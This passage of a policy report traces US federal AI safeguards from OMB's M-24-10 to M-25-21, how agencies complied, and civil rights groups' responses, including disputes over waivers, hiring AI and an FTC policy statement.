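ACLU (2023) urged OMB to emphasize that the memorandum covered law enforcement and immigration agencies, and to reconsider excluding national security systems, which are roughly government computer systems for intelligence, military command or weapons. Other commenters feared that an agency could exempt an immigration or policing tool by citing a minor national security purpose. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, commended OMB's work on transparency and risk management. It also wanted OMB to reconsider the exclusion and support an outside oversight body, according to the joint summary.

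OMB kept the exclusion. It replied that President Biden's executive order expressly barred it from covering those systems and called for a separate national security memorandum. It added that federal law limits which systems an agency can put in this category. OMB probably had no choice about the exclusion itself. But commenters had also asked it to explicitly cover systems that served both purposes, and it made no change, which left people affected by those systems without that explicit coverage.

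For ordinary law enforcement, OMB expanded the presumed list to include using biometrics to identify suspects, victims or missing people, and scanning crowds in public to identify people. Commenters had proposed banning predictive policing and emotion recognition, but OMB refused to ban any use outright. OMB believed its rule against using AI whose risks were too high addressed those concerns while still allowing beneficial uses.

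The Lawyers' Committee went further in the May 2024 comment to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. Sixteen organizations signed it, including the NAACP and EPIC. They wanted a default ban on facial recognition and predictive policing by any law enforcement agency that receives federal money. They argued that both technologies were presumptively discriminatory and violated Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded programs. A police department would get a waiver only with "clear and convincing evidence" that a specific technology, used under the department's own policies, did not discriminate.

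The May proposal would bar police from using facial recognition until they had proved that it was fair, whereas OMB's M-24-10 let an agency use it once the agency had completed the minimum practices or waived some of them. The groups also wanted vendors to hire independent auditors before deployment and every year afterwards, although OMB had accepted internal reviewers. Prosecutors and police would have to tell defendants promptly about any use of algorithms in their cases, in enough detail for an independent expert to check for racial discrimination.

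The comment cited several wrongful arrests of Black people after false facial recognition matches, and a report that New Orleans police had used the technology on Black people more than 90% of the time. The New Orleans figure measures whom the police chose to search for, not the software's accuracy, so it supports the Lawyers' Committee's argument that police can use even an unbiased tool in a discriminatory way. It is weaker evidence for a national ban, since it comes from one city and another department might use the tool differently.

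The comment also covered local police, who were mostly outside the scope of M-24-10. Young encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting conditions for federal grants but did not require them to, although the June 2023 letter that the Lawyers' Committee signed had asked for binding rules on AI that the government funds.

### The reaction in March 2024

When M-24-10 came out, the ACLU approved of the broad range of AI uses that OMB presumed to affect rights and safety. But it said the exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections, and called the memorandum "only a step".

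The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law was more positive. Hewitt called the memorandum "a major milestone" and said it met key demands of the group and its allies, including that taxpayers not pay for discriminatory technology and that any use of AI be safe and fair. The group said the memorandum advanced core parts of the Online Civil Rights Act. Its statement did not criticize the waivers or the national security exclusion. It also said the memorandum gave the public a right to opt out, which overstated what OMB had done, given the fraud exception.

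Hewitt then called on Congress to act, pointing out that no bill to regulate AI had advanced in either chamber. He wanted lawmakers to draw on the Online Civil Rights Act, which would have let individuals sue. Young had said that M-24-10 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant wrongly flagged for fraud could therefore appeal or bring a case under existing law, but could not sue the agency just for skipping the impact assessment.

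## Which of these safeguards were adopted, and which are still in force?

Agencies adopted many of M-24-10's safeguards, though most agencies needed extra time, and OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 after about a year. The new memorandum keeps impact assessments, testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeals. It drops the separate tests for discrimination and the notice to people harmed by a decision, and it keeps the chance to opt out only in pilot projects. The Lawyers' Committee also sought new legislation and enforcement of existing civil rights law, and both have fared worse.

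### How agencies applied M-24-10

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI. The main record of what they did is each agency's annual inventory of its AI uses. By December 16, 37 agencies had listed 1,757 uses, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). They marked 227 of these as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, most of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

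OMB gave 206 of the 227 an extension of up to a year, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page on the federal Chief Information Officers Council's website. Agencies most often wanted more time to do independent evaluations and impact assessments and to mitigate emerging risks. OMB considered their reasons, their plans for limiting harm in the meantime, and whether switching the AI off would interrupt a critical service.

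Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, wrote as the federal chief information officer that OMB had granted extensions in "select cases", which understates a rate of nine in ten. Agencies with extensions may still have done some of the required work. Martorana reported completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, but only about half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. Agencies had made more progress on their internal paperwork than on the safeguards a member of the public could use.

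The totals rose as more agencies reported, and by January 23, 2025, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* covered 41 agencies and 2,133 uses, 351 of them rights- or safety-impacting. The council's page gives no total for waivers, so it doesn't show how often agencies exempted themselves from a practice altogether. The figures are also self-reported, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that some offices are unsure what to include.

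### How the memorandum ended

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that M-24-10 initially remained in force because the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which began a review of the inherited policies.

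On March 6, 13 organizations wrote to OMB's new director, Russell Vought, asking him to keep the inventories and the minimum practices. The Lawyers' Committee did not sign the letter (ACLU, 2025), though the Leadership Conference, Data & Society and EPIC did. To appeal to a Republican administration, the signatories pointed out that Trump had started the inventories himself in December 2020, when he also told agencies to use AI where its benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". They also argued that Congress had left OMB little choice, since one statute requires inventories and another requires guidance on identifying and mitigating discriminatory impact. The passages they quoted from those laws do not mention notice to individuals or opting out.

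Vought rescinded M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The administration's main reason was to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption. Under M-25-21, agencies were to keep safeguards proportionate to risk and should maintain strong protections for civil rights.

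The 206 extensions partly support the complaint about bureaucracy, since agencies clearly struggled to implement the practices on time. But they are weak evidence that M-24-10 was keeping useful AI out of service, because an agency with an extension could keep using its system.

### What M-25-21 kept and what it dropped

M-25-21 merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, high-impact AI, with seven minimum practices for all of it.

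| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before use | Before use, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official accepting the risk |
| Testing before use | In realistic conditions | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Human oversight | Extra oversight for significant decisions | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
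| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Discrimination testing | Compare groups, look for stand-ins for race, reduce harmful disparities | No separate test, but the assessment must cover civil rights |
| Consultation | With affected communities | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes | No |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |

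Under M-25-21, the benefits agency with the hypothetical fraud model would still have to assess it, test it and have it reviewed by a colleague who had not helped develop it. The new signature is an improvement because it identifies someone who accepted the risk. But M-25-21 does not specifically require the agency to compare how often the model flags honest Black and white claimants. The agency's monitoring must look for violations of civil rights law, so it might find the gap anyway if it is careful, but if it is in a hurry it could check only the model's overall accuracy.

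Without notice, appeals are also less useful. Claimants can still appeal a denial, but they are unlikely to challenge the software's score if they don't know that software flagged their claim. M-25-21 also leaves out the rule against using AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks, although agencies must still stop using a system if they cannot properly mitigate the risks.

M-25-21 has its own list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In AGORA's plain-text copy, *Memo 25-21* (2025), the list still covers crime forecasting, biometric identification by police, immigration risk assessments, benefits fraud and federal hiring. It no longer includes child welfare, surveillance of children in school or the detection of emotions. Those uses could still meet the general definition, but an agency does not have to presume that they do. When a use is on the list, "an appropriate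 agency official" can now decide that it isn't high-impact. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer made that decision. The official must now notify the chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision. OMB sees the decision only on request, though agencies must still publish a summary.

Civil rights staff still have a place on agencies' AI governance boards, but chief AI officers no longer have a specific duty to work with them to identify which AI uses need safeguards.

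M-25-21 "retained a significant number" of the earlier practices, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Anex-Ries took this as a sign of wide support for safeguards. But most of what OMB removed came from the extra practices that M-24-10 had reserved for rights-impacting AI, which were aimed most directly at discrimination.

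### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies about their compliance and found mixed results. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. At the State Department, neither of the two remaining high-impact uses had information about an appeal process.

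The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search for a biometric match. Without an updated inventory, the public had no way to check whether the department had followed the safeguards. The missing inventory doesn't prove that the department skipped them, and a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days.

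Some agencies met the deadline by reclassifying some of their AI as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These may well have been reasonable corrections, since office software seldom decides anyone's rights. Civil rights groups had worried a great deal about waivers in 2023, but waivers were rare, and an agency doesn't need one for AI it decides is not high-impact. The waiver FedScoop described excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though Energy did not classify that tool as high-impact.

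The government-wide inventory for 2025 listed about 3,600 AI uses, and Government Executive (2026) counted 445 that agencies deemed high-impact. That is about 12%, down from roughly 16% in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the drop is due to NASA, whose listed uses rose from 18 to 425 after it began including research projects. Without NASA, the share would be about 14%.

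Agencies also listed 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that they judged not to be. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the data, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. M-24-10, the Biden administration's memo, had also used the phrase.

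### Hiring and homeland security

The phrase became more important in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. M-25-21, however, presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that AI is not usually the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result. The office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

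Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job. The office's reasoning holds if officials review each applicant. But if software ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 files, the ranking effectively determines the outcome for the other 480.

A new Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which still included OMB's M-25-21 when FedScoop reported on the changes in October. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center nevertheless called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s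 updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that the civil rights office does not independently review waivers and that waivers have no expiration date. The department also removed or edited language about promoting equity and underserved communities.

### Congress and disparate impact

The Lawyers' Committee has also sought a law that, unlike the OMB memoranda, would bind private companies. Senator Edward Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it in December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill closely resembles the group's Online Civil Rights Act. Both would ban algorithmic discrimination, require audits and let individuals sue.

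On July 16, 2026, the Lawyers' Committee joined 29 other organizations in asking a House Democratic commission on AI to support much the same measures. The letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) called for independent audits, a private right of action, and disparate impact liability for both developers and deployers. The signatories argued that if victims had to prove intent, companies would have a reason to avoid learning how their systems behaved. A company that never compared results by race could truthfully say it knew of no disparity. The letter also asked that any federal law leave state AI laws in place.

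They raised this because the administration has been trying to end disparate impact liability. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, which weakened the legal basis for the Lawyers' Committee's 2024 proposal on police technology. The Committee's *Administrative and Public Comments* page lists its objections to two similar changes. In June 2025, it opposed an Energy Department rule ending Title VI protections against policies with unjustified discriminatory effects. That December, it and the ACLU opposed a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposal to remove disparate impact from the rules on credit discrimination.

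An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a rejected job applicant can still sue an employer over biased software. But there could be less evidence for such cases. In August 2026, the Lawyers' Committee helped lead a comment against an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plan to stop collecting data on the race, ethnicity and sex of employers' workforces, according to the 2026 part of its *Administrative and Public Comments*.

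### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

In 2022, the Lawyers' Committee asked the FTC to treat discriminatory uses of data as an unfair trade practice. A December 2025 executive order directed the commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs", and the commission published a proposed policy statement on July 7, 2026. On July 31, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the commission to withdraw the statement, seeking to stop it from treating some efforts to prevent discrimination as deceptive.

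As quoted in the comment, the commission reasoned that consumers "overwhelmingly trust" AI systems to pursue the consumers' own objectives. A company that steers its outputs toward "unexpected objectives" is therefore likely to deceive them, and following a state law would not necessarily protect the company. The concern makes some sense when a developer advertises the most accurate answer available and secretly supplies a different one.

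The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that the FTC had cited no consumer whom a company deceived by complying with such a law. The only state AI law the statement named was Colorado's, which the state largely repealed before it took effect. The group also cited surveys showing that many people distrust AI, and pointed out that the FTC's test for deception applies to specific claims, not to general attitudes toward a technology.

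The group's best example was software that approves white applicants for an apartment and rejects similar Black applicants. The group argued that, under the commission's theory, a company that fixed this could be deceiving its customers. The commission's reasoning focuses on the landlord who uses the software, but civil rights law also protects the tenant being screened. Reducing a disparity also doesn't always make a system less accurate, as the invented hiring example illustrates.

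The group made a weaker argument when it said that generative AI predicts words and is not designed to provide the truth. Companies advertise their systems as reliable, and the FTC can reasonably hold them to that claim.

More practically, the Lawyers' Committee worried that companies would stop testing for bias and correcting it because they couldn't tell which corrections might lead to an FTC case. It thought the statement could discourage companies from complying with older laws on disparate impact and new laws on AI. The group's list of its comments, which runs to October 2026, shows no decision by the FTC.
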